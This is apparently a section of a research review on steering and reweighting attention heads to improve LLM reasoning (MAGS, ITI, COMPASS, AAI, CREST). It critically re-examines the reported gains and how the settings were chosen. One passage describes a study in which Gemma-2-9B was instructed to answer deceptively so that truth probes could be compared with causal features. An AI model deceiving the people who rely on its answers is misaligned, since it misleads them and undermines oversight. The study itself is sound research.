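Steering or reweighting a head can keep whatever is useful in its output, which a knock-out would discard. No published study appears to compare these methods with TCR on the same problems, so it isn't clear that any of them works better. Manifold-Guided Attention Steering (MAGS), the one aimed most directly at reasoning errors, gained at most 5.2 points in tests on mathematics and programming, and that figure is probably an overestimate.

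### The same push at every token

MAGS grew out of a simpler method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues built to make models more truthful. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes in LLaMA-7B did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. They chose the 48 heads with the best probes, out of 1,024. For each one they found the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. ITI then changes the head's output a to

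a_new = a + α · σ · θ

Here θ is that direction scaled to length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the head's output moves three units along θ at every token the model generates.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt alone scored higher, at 49.5%. Stronger shifts made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which lowered the combined score past a certain strength. In a separate comparison, shifting only the selected heads scored 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for shifting every head.

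The added vector never changes, so developers can store it in the model's bias terms, where it adds almost no computing time.

### Correcting a head only when it drifts

MAGS, by contrast, leaves a head alone until its output drifts too far. To find the directions of drift, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues first compute, for each problem i and each head,

δ_i = average output over the wrong solutions − average output over the right ones

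The averages cover every token. Taking the difference between the averages for correct and wrong solutions to the same problem cancels whatever the topic contributes to both. If the researchers had analyzed the wrong solutions alone, the main directions would mostly have reflected topic and difficulty.

They then stack the differences as the rows of a matrix D and apply singular value decomposition:

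D = U · Σ · Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the differences each accounts for. The top k of them, written as rows, form a matrix B, and the space they span is the error subspace. While the model generates text, MAGS computes a proximity score at each token:

d = ‖B(a − μ)‖²

Here μ is the head's average output over all the correct solutions. The score is the squared distance that the output has moved from μ within the error subspace. If it exceeds a threshold τ, MAGS replaces the output with

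a_new = a − α · Bᵀ · B(a − μ)

Here α is the share of the movement within the error subspace that MAGS removes.

The threshold is a chosen percentile of the scores at tokens in correct solutions, so MAGS will still edit some correct steps. With the 95th percentile, for example, it would edit about 5% of the tokens in similar correct solutions, or about 15 tokens in a 300-token answer.

### A two-dimensional example

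Suppose a head's output has two numbers, and three problems give the differences (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6). The decomposition finds the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), with singular values of 11.2 and 1. Keeping only the stronger direction gives B = (0.6, 0.8). Let μ = (1, 2), the threshold = 9 and α = 1.

At one token, the head's output is (5, 4):

a − μ = (4, 2)

B(a − μ) = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4

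d = 4² = 16, which is above 9

a_new = (5, 4) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

The correction removes all four units of the output's drift along B. The output stays two units from μ along the other direction.

At the next token, the output is (2, 3). It has drifted only 1.4 units, for a score of 1.96, so MAGS leaves it alone. A fixed shift of three units in the opposite direction would subtract (1.8, 2.4) at both tokens. That would reduce the first drift from 4 units to 1 but change the second from 1.4 to −1.6, which is further from the average.

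Because MAGS squares the distance, it corrects any unusual output along B, whether or not it resembles an error. For example, an output of (−1.4, −1.2) is also four units from μ, but on the side away from the wrong solutions. It scores 16 too, so MAGS would pull it back to the average.

### Does the score find the error?

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues rank the heads by how well their scores separate wrong solutions from right ones, and edit only the top one or three, because monitoring every head would be wasteful. They measure this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. In the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they examined, only scattered heads exceeded 0.65.

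Some of that separation could come from length. This check scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more chances of a high score. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.649 for predicting wrong answers from the number of steps alone, using the same model on GSM8K.

The check also covers whole solutions rather than individual steps. The averages behind B include the correct steps before a mistake, and a high score in a wrong solution may not fall on the wrong step. Comparing the scores with the position of each first error would show whether MAGS acts at the right moment. If it does, it could catch errors that TCR's entropy detector misses, because the score doesn't depend on the model being uncertain. It would also take far less compute, since scoring three heads against four directions, with outputs of 128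 numbers, takes about 1,500 multiplications per token.

### Small gains and wide intervals

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues adapted ITI to reasoning by finding its directions from correct and incorrect solutions, then compared it with MAGS on two models. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model and test | Problems | Unedited | ITI | MAGS |
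|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 500 | 47.8 (42.8–51.6) | 49.8 (45.6–54.0) | 53.0 (48.6–57.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1,319 | 86.0 (84.1–87.9) | 85.5 (83.6–87.4) | 86.7 (84.8–88.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 164 | 56.1 (49.4–64.0) | 57.3 (49.4–64.6) | 60.4 (52.4–67.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 427 | 56.2 (51.5–60.9) | 54.8 (50.1–59.5) | 57.4 (52.7–62.1) |
| Gemma-4-E4b, MATH-500 | 500 | 61.4 (57.2–65.6) | 64.6 (60.4–68.8) | 64.8 (60.6–69.0) |
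| Gemma-4-E4b, GSM8K | 1,319 | 89.9 (88.7–91.1) | 91.3 (89.7–92.7) | 91.3 (89.8–92.8) |
| Gemma-4-E4b, HumanEval | 164 | 56.0 (48.2–63.4) | 46.3 (38.4–53.7) | 60.4 (52.4–67.7) |
| Gemma-4-E4b, MBPP | 427 | 58.7 (54.3–63.5) | 55.7 (51.1–60.4) | 60.4 (55.7–64.9) |

MAGS scored higher than the unedited model in all eight rows, but the intervals overlap in every one. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because both versions answered the same problems. On MATH-500, MAGS solved 26 more problems with Llama. That gain would be within two standard errors of zero only if more than about 170 of the 500 answers had switched between right and wrong. On GSM8K, it solved about ten more out of 1,319, which would be within two standard errors of zero if 25 answers had switched.

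MAGS and ITI score about the same on mathematics tests with Gemma, so the monitoring and the threshold added no measurable benefit there. The evidence that MAGS works better than a fixed shift comes mainly from programming tests.

ITI did better on one other task. When GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model, wrote 500 chemical structures as text, ITI raised the share of valid ones from 50.4% to 57.8%, and MAGS raised it to 54.8%. However, a docking program predicted that ITI's molecules would bind slightly less well to the target protein than the unedited model's, and that those from MAGS would bind slightly better.

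### The best setting came from the test problems

Llama's 53.0% on MATH-500 is also the best result in a comparison of MAGS settings on MATH-500 itself:

| Heads edited | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | – | – | 49.2% | 53.0% |
| Top three | 50.2% | 49.8% | 49.2% | 53.0% |

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues say they limited the number of heads and the range of strengths to keep interference low, but they don't mention using a separate set of problems to choose among the settings. If they chose after seeing these scores, 53.0% is too optimistic an estimate for new problems. The four settings with α below 1 average 49.6%, a gain of only 1.8 points. Accuracy falls slightly as α rises from 0.3 to 0.7, then jumps by 3.8 points, so luck could plausibly explain part of the best result. Running α = 1 on fresh problems would show whether the gain holds.

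Editing one head worked exactly as well as editing three at the two strengths where the researchers tested both. The other two heads may have triggered so rarely that they changed hardly any answers.

ITI's 49.8% was likewise the best of nine settings on the same problems, so picking the best setting favoured both methods over the unedited model. ITI's accuracy varied much more across settings, falling to 21.4% at the highest strength. Its best result came at the lowest strength and with the most heads tested, so an even weaker shift, or one spread over more heads, might have narrowed the gap with MAGS.

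### Why constant edits damage right answers

Gemma solved 16 fewer HumanEval problems with ITI than without edits, and seven more with MAGS. A program usually fails if a single token is wrong, and ITI's constant push disturbs every token, including those that were already right. But ITI slightly raised Llama's score on the same problems. Contrastive decoding, which compares the token probabilities of a large and a small model and edits no heads, lowered Gemma's score even more than ITI did, to 43.3%.

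The balance between repairs and damage depends on how good the model already is. If it gets a share A of problems right, and an edit repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, then

change in accuracy = r(1 − A) − bA

To break even at 86% accuracy, the edit has to correct wrong answers at more than six times the rate at which it spoils right ones, while at 48% roughly equal rates are enough. Restricting the edit to likely errors helps because it leaves most right answers alone.

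Sun and colleagues edited the text instead of the heads. Just before Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave its answer to a GSM8K problem, they inserted a sentence such as "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully." Accuracy fell by 36.0 points when they did this every time, but by only 0.6 points when they did it only after a classifier predicted a wrong answer.

The most successful insertion started another numbered step. It lowered accuracy by 1.6 points when Sun and colleagues always used it, and raised it by 0.9 points when they used it only on solutions that a classifier flagged. The classifier flagged about 162 solutions, 90 of them wrong. The extra step corrected 26 of those 90 but spoiled 14 of the roughly 72 correct ones, so even with a fairly good classifier, new errors offset more than half of the corrections.

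*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports the same problem with AdaRAS, a method that edits single neurons. Early versions corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong. A later version added a classifier that predicts from the prompt whether the model will fail, and it edits neurons only when the classifier predicts failure.

A shift that is too strong for a model can evidently ruin a single prediction as well as a long chain of reasoning. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* tests ITI on multiple-choice questions, where the model makes one prediction per question. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 37.5% for Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions and from 59.9% to 39.8% for Mistral-7B on MMLU, with large differences between runs. It hardly changed for Gemma-2-9B on MMLU.

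Permanently switching off heads can be just as harmful. In the same paper, switching off the heads that promoted confident errors in Llama-3.1-8B cut its MMLU accuracy to 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Switching off the same number of random heads did similar damage. The method's final version avoids this by switching off only six to eight heads, which keeps accuracy at about 61%. Its main benefit is that the model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely.

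An edit can avoid damage and still fix few errors. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve puzzles by combining six numbers to reach a target. The model can backtrack from dead ends. Late in a solution, probes on its internal activity could predict whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. But steering heads along the directions associated with correct answers had almost no net effect. One of the best settings repaired five of 256 answers and spoiled four. Steering at more points mostly spoiled more answers.

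This result is a reason for caution about MAGS, which chooses heads by how well they separate right solutions from wrong ones. A head can reflect an error without having caused it, so correcting its output may not improve the answer. But Nwadike and colleagues tested fixed directions in a tiny model, so their result doesn't rule out gains in a larger model from a correction that depends on the head's current output.

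### Changing where heads attend

Attention-Aware Intervention (AAI), by Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, acts only while the model reads the question, not during its reasoning steps. In logic puzzles, it strengthens the link between a rule's label and its text, but only in heads with a particular attention pattern.

To find these heads, the researchers arrange each head's attention weights in a grid, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it attends to. They mark every cell with a weight above 0.04. The head's diagonal score is the share of marked cells that have another marked cell one row down and one column to the right.

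Two kinds of head score high. In anchor heads, each token attends mostly to itself. In copy heads, successive tokens of a repeated phrase attend to successive tokens of the original. AAI edits the 7% to 20% of heads that score above 0.3. In a model with 784 heads, that would be between 55 and 157 heads, many more than the other methods edit.

For each link it strengthens, AAI adds this amount to the attention score before the softmax:

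c × median + b

The median is taken over the head's own scores. With the standard setting of c = 1 and b = 0, a median of 1 multiplies the link's weight, relative to unedited tokens, by about 2.7. But attention scores can be negative, and a median of −1 would multiply the relative weight by 0.37, so the standard setting could weaken some of the links it is meant to strengthen.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue tested AAI on three models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, using two prompt styles and up to five tests. Of the 27 comparisons, AAI raised accuracy in 23, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in two. Most of the gains were small, and the median change was 0.8 points. On ProofWriter, a set of 600 logic problems, Qwen3-32B rose from 79.7% to 82.5%, or 17 more correct answers. The researchers give no confidence intervals, but as with TCR, the consistency of the gains is more convincing than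 any single gain.

Choosing heads by their patterns may not matter much. Reweighting every head also improved the two 32-billion-parameter models. So did reweighting a different group, the aggregation heads, which spread information from one token to many later ones. The benefit may come largely from giving the model information about which label belongs to which rule. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue still prefer to edit anchor and copy heads because the gains were steadier across models.

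Few-shot Attention Intervention, from *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), doesn't choose heads. The paper reports that models sometimes copy details from the worked examples in a prompt. In one case, Llama-3-8B-Instruct took a statement from an example, that a jar holds 160 quarters, and used it in its solution to a different problem.

They traced such errors to tokens that have taken in little information from the text around them. In each layer, the method calculates the weight a token gives itself, averaged over all the heads. A token counts as isolated if this average is more than 1 divided by its position in its example, which is roughly the weight it would get if attention were spread evenly. For the 20th token, the threshold is 5%. The method then blocks attention from the token being generated to isolated tokens, in every head of that layer. In a test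 with one example per prompt, this blocked about 16% of the example's tokens for Llama-3-8B, often equals signs and other mathematical symbols.

Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.9% on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra questions, and from 70.3% to 71.2% on GSM8K. Llama-3-70B got one more question right on AQuA and showed no gain on GSM8K. When Yan and colleagues blocked all the example tokens instead, the distraction decreased, but the model wrote out its reasoning less often and its accuracy dropped substantially on problems it had reliably solved. Like broad edits to heads, this broad edit to tokens removed something useful along with the cause of the errors.

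### When the model thinks 9.11 is larger than 9.8

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) corrects a mistake in a single comparison, whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly with one prompt layout and incorrectly with another. Sandoval ran the model on both layouts and copied the output of the attention block in layer 10 from the successful run into the failing one. The model then answered correctly. Copying from layer 9 or 11 didn't work, and copying the output of an entire layer produced gibberish.

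Sandoval reports that editing any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in the 32-head layer repaired the error every time. Editing only seven never did, and editing odd-numbered heads never helped. This pattern would be strange, since nothing in the model's design distinguishes even heads from odd ones.

The evidence for this pattern is weak. Sandoval describes testing every combination of even-numbered heads and every combination of odd-numbered heads, 50 times each. That would take about 6.5 million runs, but Sandoval reports just over 3,000 trials. Sandoval also says in one place that the repair needs all 32 heads and in another that eight are enough, and gives conflicting accounts of which layout causes the error.

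The reported 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials amount to one success. Sandoval set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked its most likely token, and repeating the same prompt should give the same answer. Varying the numbers is a better test, and Sandoval tried five pairs. The model made the error on only two of them. The repair worked for one (9.8 and 9.11) but failed for the other (10.9 and 10.11).

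Copying also reversed the answer in the other direction, which is good evidence that layer 10's attention output affects this comparison. But using copying as a repair requires a run in which the model has already answered the same question correctly, and a user who knew which layout worked could use that layout instead. In a long chain of reasoning, there is usually no successful run to copy from, and the next error may involve different numbers, a different step and different heads.

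## Do some edits change how the model reasons instead of correcting its mistakes?

An edit can raise a model's accuracy without correcting any of its steps. For example, a model that gives only final answers to word problems will solve more of them if an edit makes it write out its working. This is elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has. TCR is meant to repair reasoning, which means correcting a step the model would otherwise have got wrong.

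A simple equation separates the two. Suppose a model writes out its working on a share d of the problems. It gets a share A_w of those right, and a share A_b of the problems it answers without working:

accuracy = d · A_w + (1 − d) · A_b

Elicitation raises d, and repair raises A_w. COMPASS, which adds a fixed vector to selected heads, seems mainly to raise d. CREST is for models that already reason at great length, and it makes them reason less.

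### How COMPASS picks its heads

Dutta and colleagues start from a prompt that asks for the answer alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ends with "Give me the answer directly." They run the model with this prompt once on each training problem, record every head's output at the last token of the prompt, and grade the answer. The edit follows ITI, with right and wrong answers in place of true and false ones. Each head gets a correctness direction θ, and COMPASS shifts each selected head's output by α standard deviations (σ) along that head's θ.

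COMPASS ranks heads by logit attribution rather than by their probes. Logit attribution estimates how a head's shift would change the logits (scores before softmax) of particular tokens, in this case the ones that open an answer. Llama's right answers tended to start with "To", as in "To find the total", and its wrong ones with a dollar sign.

Let Δp_t be the share of right answers that start with token t, minus the share of wrong answers that do. For each unit of α, the head adds a vector δ to the residual stream, and its score is the sum of the resulting changes in token scores, each weighted by Δp:

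δ = σθ · W_O

score = Σ_t Δp_t · (δ · W_U)_t

Suppose "To" opens 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while the dollar sign opens 10% and 50%. Each token's weight is the difference between its two frequencies, so the weights are +0.4 and −0.4. A head that raises the score of "To" by 0.5 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 0.25 gets 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.25) = 0.30. A head that only affects tokens equally common in both groups gets zero, however large its shift. The calculation therefore favours heads that push towards certain opening tokens, without measuring whether they help with the arithmetic.

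The score leaves out what later layers do to a head's output, so it is unreliable for comparing heads at different depths. Dutta and colleagues therefore add up the positive scores in each layer. The totals are near zero for the first two-thirds of the network and rise sharply in the last few layers. They try several groups of late layers on 300 separate problems, then steer the eight highest-scoring heads in the best group. In the examples they chart, the best group was the last layer alone for Llama and the last two for Qwen3-4B. They also set α on those 300 problems, so the test scores avoid the selection problem that may have inflated the best MAGS result.

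In the Llama example, α is 15.66, so the edit moves each selected head's output almost 16 standard deviations along θ. The GSM8K and MATH data used for fitting have equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a head's average outputs on the two can be at most two standard deviations apart. COMPASS therefore pushes the output more than seven times as far as it would need to move from its average on wrong answers to its average on right ones.

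### Short derivations instead of bare answers

In one GSM8K problem, a woman has 30 sheep, half of which give 1 kg of milk a day and half 2 kg. With the direct prompt, Llama answered 15 kg. With COMPASS, it began "To find the total milk collected", worked out 15 kg and 30 kg for the two halves, and added them to get the correct total of 45 kg. Wei and colleagues produced the same kind of change in 2022 by adding worked steps to the prompt.

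The fairest comparison is therefore with a prompt that asks for a chain of thought:

| Model and test | Direct prompt | COMPASS | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0% | 85.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% |
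| Gemma4-12B, SVAMP | 74.7% | 79.3% | 94.3% |

COMPASS beat the direct prompt in all six of these rows, but it beat the chain-of-thought prompt in only two. It won those two by four problems out of 1,319 on GSM8K and by two out of 300 on SVAMP, a set of one-step arithmetic problems.

On MATH-500, Llama gained only 2.8 points, or 14 problems. Its "direct" answers to the benchmark's problems averaged 345 tokens, so it was probably already showing its working in many cases. In the MAGS tests, the same model scored 47.8% with no edit. But average length doesn't explain everything, because Qwen3-4B's direct answers averaged 250 tokens and COMPASS still raised its score from 55.2% to 77.8%.

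The size of the gain also depends on how little the model writes when it answers directly. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) prompted the same Llama model to answer directly, and it wrote only 17 tokens on average and solved 24.5% of the GSM8K problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a model's internal vector into many features, few of them active at once. Strengthening one feature only at the first generated token raised accuracy to 73.3%. That gain of 48.8 points is almost three times the gain from COMPASS, though the final accuracy is lower than with COMPASS.

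These figures allow a rough estimate of d. If Llama solves 83.4% of GSM8K problems with working and 24.5% without, its 66.8% under the direct prompt of Dutta and colleagues implies that it showed its working on about 72% of them:

0.718 × 83.4 + 0.282 × 24.5 = 66.8

Raising that share to 100% would give 83.4%, almost exactly the COMPASS score, even if the working itself did not improve. This estimate mixes two sets of experiments and assumes that the problems with and without working were equally hard. Even so, elicitation alone could account for the whole gain.

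Some of the paper's own figures disagree. The unedited scores are lower in the ablations, the experiments that remove or change one part of the method, than in the main results:

| Model and test | Unedited, main results | Unedited, ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2% | 53.8% |

Llama's gain on GSM8K is therefore 16.9 points from one baseline and 18.7 from the other. The models always picked their most likely token, so repeated runs should have given the same results. Grading may explain the difference, because Dutta and colleagues used a second grading pass that could only add correct answers, and the lower baselines may have been computed without it. The abstract gives an average gain of 16 points on GSM8K, but the gains in the main results average 23 points across the three models.

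### Would a single word do the same?

When COMPASS steers only Llama's last layer, the edit comes too late to change the reasoning directly. Only one feed-forward block and the matrix that produces the token scores come after the edited heads. The edit leaves all the keys and values unchanged, so it can affect later steps only through the words the model writes. It also adds the same vector for every problem, so it can't supply the answer to a particular sum. The model's ordinary processing must do the arithmetic once the opening words have started a derivation.

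In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that they added to the residual stream. The vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model more likely to start with "To". When they left out the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt instead, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the word was "Step". Adding it to the prompt worked better than the last-layer vector when the model always picked its most likely token, perhaps because the vector also disturbed later steps.

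Opening words don't explain the gains from every kind of steering. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors in the middle layers brought average accuracy to about 40%, compared with 29.4% for the last-layer vector. But COMPASS works in late layers and favours the same opening word, so it should be tested with the control that Sinii and colleagues used. Dutta and colleagues don't include this control. Adding "To" to their direct prompt, without editing any heads, would show how much of the gain depends on steering.

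The ablations are consistent with the edits simply pushing the model to show its working. Steering one head instead of eight gave Llama 75.1% on GSM8K, which kept about 10 of the 18.7 points gained with eight. Steering one head is unlikely to correct half of a model's varied mistakes, but it could plausibly change how an answer begins.

Reversing the direction cut Llama's accuracy from 82.9% to 46.8%, well below the unedited score, and cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 77.6% to 28.0%. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the direction points towards correctness. A direction that pointed towards showing working would give much the same result, because reversing it would favour bare answers. The two are hard to separate in this data. Under the direct prompt, answers with working are more likely to be right, so the labels "right" and "wrong" partly reflect whether the model showed its working.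 Fitting the direction only on problems that the model answered without working would separate them.

### Readable heads and causal heads

The COMPASS experiments are also relevant to the earlier point that a head can reflect an error without causing it. Nearly every head has a correctness direction, because its average outputs on right and wrong answers almost always differ a little, so having one doesn't show that the head affects the answer.

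The paper's best evidence comes from steering eight random heads in the same layers as the selected ones, each along its own correctness direction. On MATH-500, Llama scored 41.1% with the random heads steered, compared with 40.8% unedited and 45.0% with the selected heads steered. Steering the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. The test would be more informative on GSM8K, where the edit improves accuracy much more.

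Dutta and colleagues also cite ITI, which steers the most readable heads, to support the claim that readable heads have no effect. In their tests, ITI cut Llama's MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 23.6% but raised its GSM8K score from 66.8% to 73.8%. This is weak support for the claim, since the 17-point drop on MATH-500 shows that steering these heads clearly influenced the output, though often in a harmful way.

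Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured more directly how much the features that track truth overlap with those that affect the model's answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the residual stream at one layer into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with a truth probe and, separately, by how much a small change in each moved the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance alone would give fewer than one.

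Removing 16 shared features flipped 13.0% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 26.9%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only ones flipped 8.5%.

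In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features that strongly affected the answers changed 86 of them from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True", but didn't improve accuracy. A large effect on the answers is therefore not evidence that an edit corrects the model's mistakes.

Vectors that a probe reads poorly can also affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the objects' vectors influenced the final count even though a probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the last layers, a probe could read the count well, but changing the vectors had little effect. Choosing heads by probe accuracy can therefore include heads that don't matter and miss some that do.

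### CREST makes long reasoning shorter

Reasoning models often stop to check a result or try another approach. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed CREST to suppress some of this behavior in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*. They split each chain of thought into steps at its blank lines, then labeled a step non-linear if it contained any of ten phrases, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify", and linear otherwise.

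The researchers then train a probe on each head to distinguish the two kinds of step, and keep the heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, they average its output over the non-linear steps. They clean up the average by projecting it onto the main directions in which the outputs of that layer's heads vary, which gives a steering direction v. During generation, CREST removes the part of the head's output x that lies along v and stretches the rest to the original length. If v has length 1,

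r = x − (x · v) v

x_new = r · ‖x‖ / ‖r‖

For example, if x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then r is (0, 4). Rescaling r to the original output's length of 5 gives (0, 5). This rotates the output away from v. The formula has no strength setting to tune, and CREST applies it only at the end of each step.

In an early version, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the direction instead. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, took 17 steps without the edit, 12 with non-linear reasoning suppressed and 45 with it amplified, and reached the right answer each time. Over 100 problems, editing the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes hardly changed the number of steps. In this case, the heads with accurate probes did affect the behavior the probes detected.

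These models also catch their own mistakes by checking and backtracking, so CREST removes some chances to fix errors. It works only to the extent that many of the checks are unnecessary. Feng and colleagues found that abandoned attempts can bias later steps, so having fewer of them could raise accuracy. Accuracy could also rise because each answer is limited to 32,768 tokens. A model that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no credit, so shorter reasoning can turn an unfinished answer into a correct one without correcting any step. Zhang and colleagues report that a few answers still hit the limit with CREST, usually because the model was repeating itself.

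### Seven problems out of forty

The largest gain Zhang and colleagues report for CREST is 17.5 points, for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on AMC23, a set of school competition problems. According to *AlphaOne* (2025), AMC23 has 40 problems, so the gain is seven problems. Even if CREST made no correct answers wrong, the standard error of the gain would be about 6 points.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful check because it reports repeated runs of the same unedited models, with ten random seeds for AMC23 and AIME25 and three for MATH-500. The last column gives the paper's averages, with the standard deviation between runs.

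| Model and test | Problems | Unedited | CREST | Tokens saved | Unedited, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AMC23 | 40 | 72.5% | 90.0% | 38% | 71.5% ± 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME25 | 30 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 31% | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, MATH-500 | 500 | 84.0% | 84.8% | 25% | 84.9% ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AMC23 | 40 | 87.5% | 92.5% | 33% | 91.5% ± 2.7 |
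| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME25 | 30 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 33% | 39.0% ± 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH-500 | 500 | 91.6% | 92.4% | 34% | 94.1% ± 0.3 |

A lucky seed probably doesn't explain the 90.0%, which is more than four standard deviations above the average unedited score. But no other score in the CREST column stands out this way. The 7B model's 92.5% on AMC23 is close to its unedited average, so much of its five-point gain may reflect an unlucky unedited run. On MATH-500, which has far more problems, both models gained 0.8 points and finished no higher than their unedited averages. These comparisons are approximate because the two groups used different software and settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the hardware could move scores on a similar 30-problem test by up to 8 points.

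The CREST paper also reports two different gains for the 1.5B model on AIME25. One table shows an increase from 20.0% to 30.0%, and another shows 17.0% to 20.3%, a gain of 3.3 points. AIME25 has 30 problems, so a single run can't score 17.0% or 20.3%. These figures may be averages over several runs, which would make them the better estimate.

The saving in tokens is much more consistent. The second table covers five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of AIME problems. CREST cut token use in all ten comparisons, by 8% to 33%. Accuracy was unchanged or rose by a few hundredths of a point in five of them, and rose by 2.0 to 6.7 points in the other five. The main benefit of CREST therefore seems to be shorter answers with similar accuracy.

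CREST also edits more than a few heads. By default it steers 38% of them, or about 298 of the 784 heads in DeepSeek-R1-7B. Zhang and colleagues steer 7% in their early experiments and give 10% in their description of the method, but they adopted 38% because it worked best. They chose this share using AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and they also report results on those problems.

A simpler method lowers the scores of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" without editing any heads. With the 7B model on MATH-500, it matched CREST's 92.4% accuracy but saved 21% of the tokens, compared with CREST's 34%. Another method, Dynasor, stops the model once its provisional answers agree. With the 1.5B model on MATH-500, it scored 89.0% using 3,267 tokens, while CREST scored 84.8% using 4,106. But neither method raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on AMC23.

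### Telling a repair from a change of manner

One way to check whether an edit improves the reasoning itself is to compare the edited model with the best ordinary prompt, since the choice of prompt can matter as much as the edit. When He and colleagues added steering to a chain-of-thought prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score rose from 79.3% to 84.1%. But the same model scored 83.4% without steering when Dutta and colleagues used a different chain-of-thought prompt, only 0.7 points below the steered score. In four of the six models that He and colleagues tested, adding steering to the chain-of-thought prompt changed the GSM8K score by 1.4 points or less.

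The token limit also needs to be high enough for the model to finish its answers. With a chain of thought, Qwen3-4B scored 61.1% in He and colleagues' experiments and 92.3% in Dutta and colleagues', which allowed 2,048 tokens. In He and colleagues' experiments, the model's answers to a harder science test averaged 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests a limit of about 512. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, it probably cut off many correct solutions, which would make a method that produces shorter answers look better than it is.

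Length also matters for COMPASS, whose clearest advantage over a chain-of-thought prompt is shorter output. On MATH-500, Llama used 515 tokens with COMPASS and 788 with the prompt. But for problems with three or more steps, the prompt requires a numbered heading and an explanation at each step. A prompt requiring only brief working would be a fairer comparison and might save as many tokens.

A more direct check is to take a chain with a known mistake, keep the text before the mistake, switch on the edit and see whether the model now gets that step right. Li and colleagues did this for TCR by knocking out single heads at new wrong predictions, and the right token's probability rose. Their prompts already contained worked solutions, so getting the model to show its working can't explain the gains from TCR. These results are evidence that the edit repairs individual tokens, though why the knock-outs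 work remains uncertain.

The same test would work for COMPASS. Suppose Llama, under a chain-of-thought prompt, is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54. If steering the selected heads at that point doesn't change the 54 to 56, it doesn't correct that error, however much it helps under the direct prompt. CREST is best tested on chains in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it after writing "Wait". Suppressing that step would show how often CREST prevents a useful correction.

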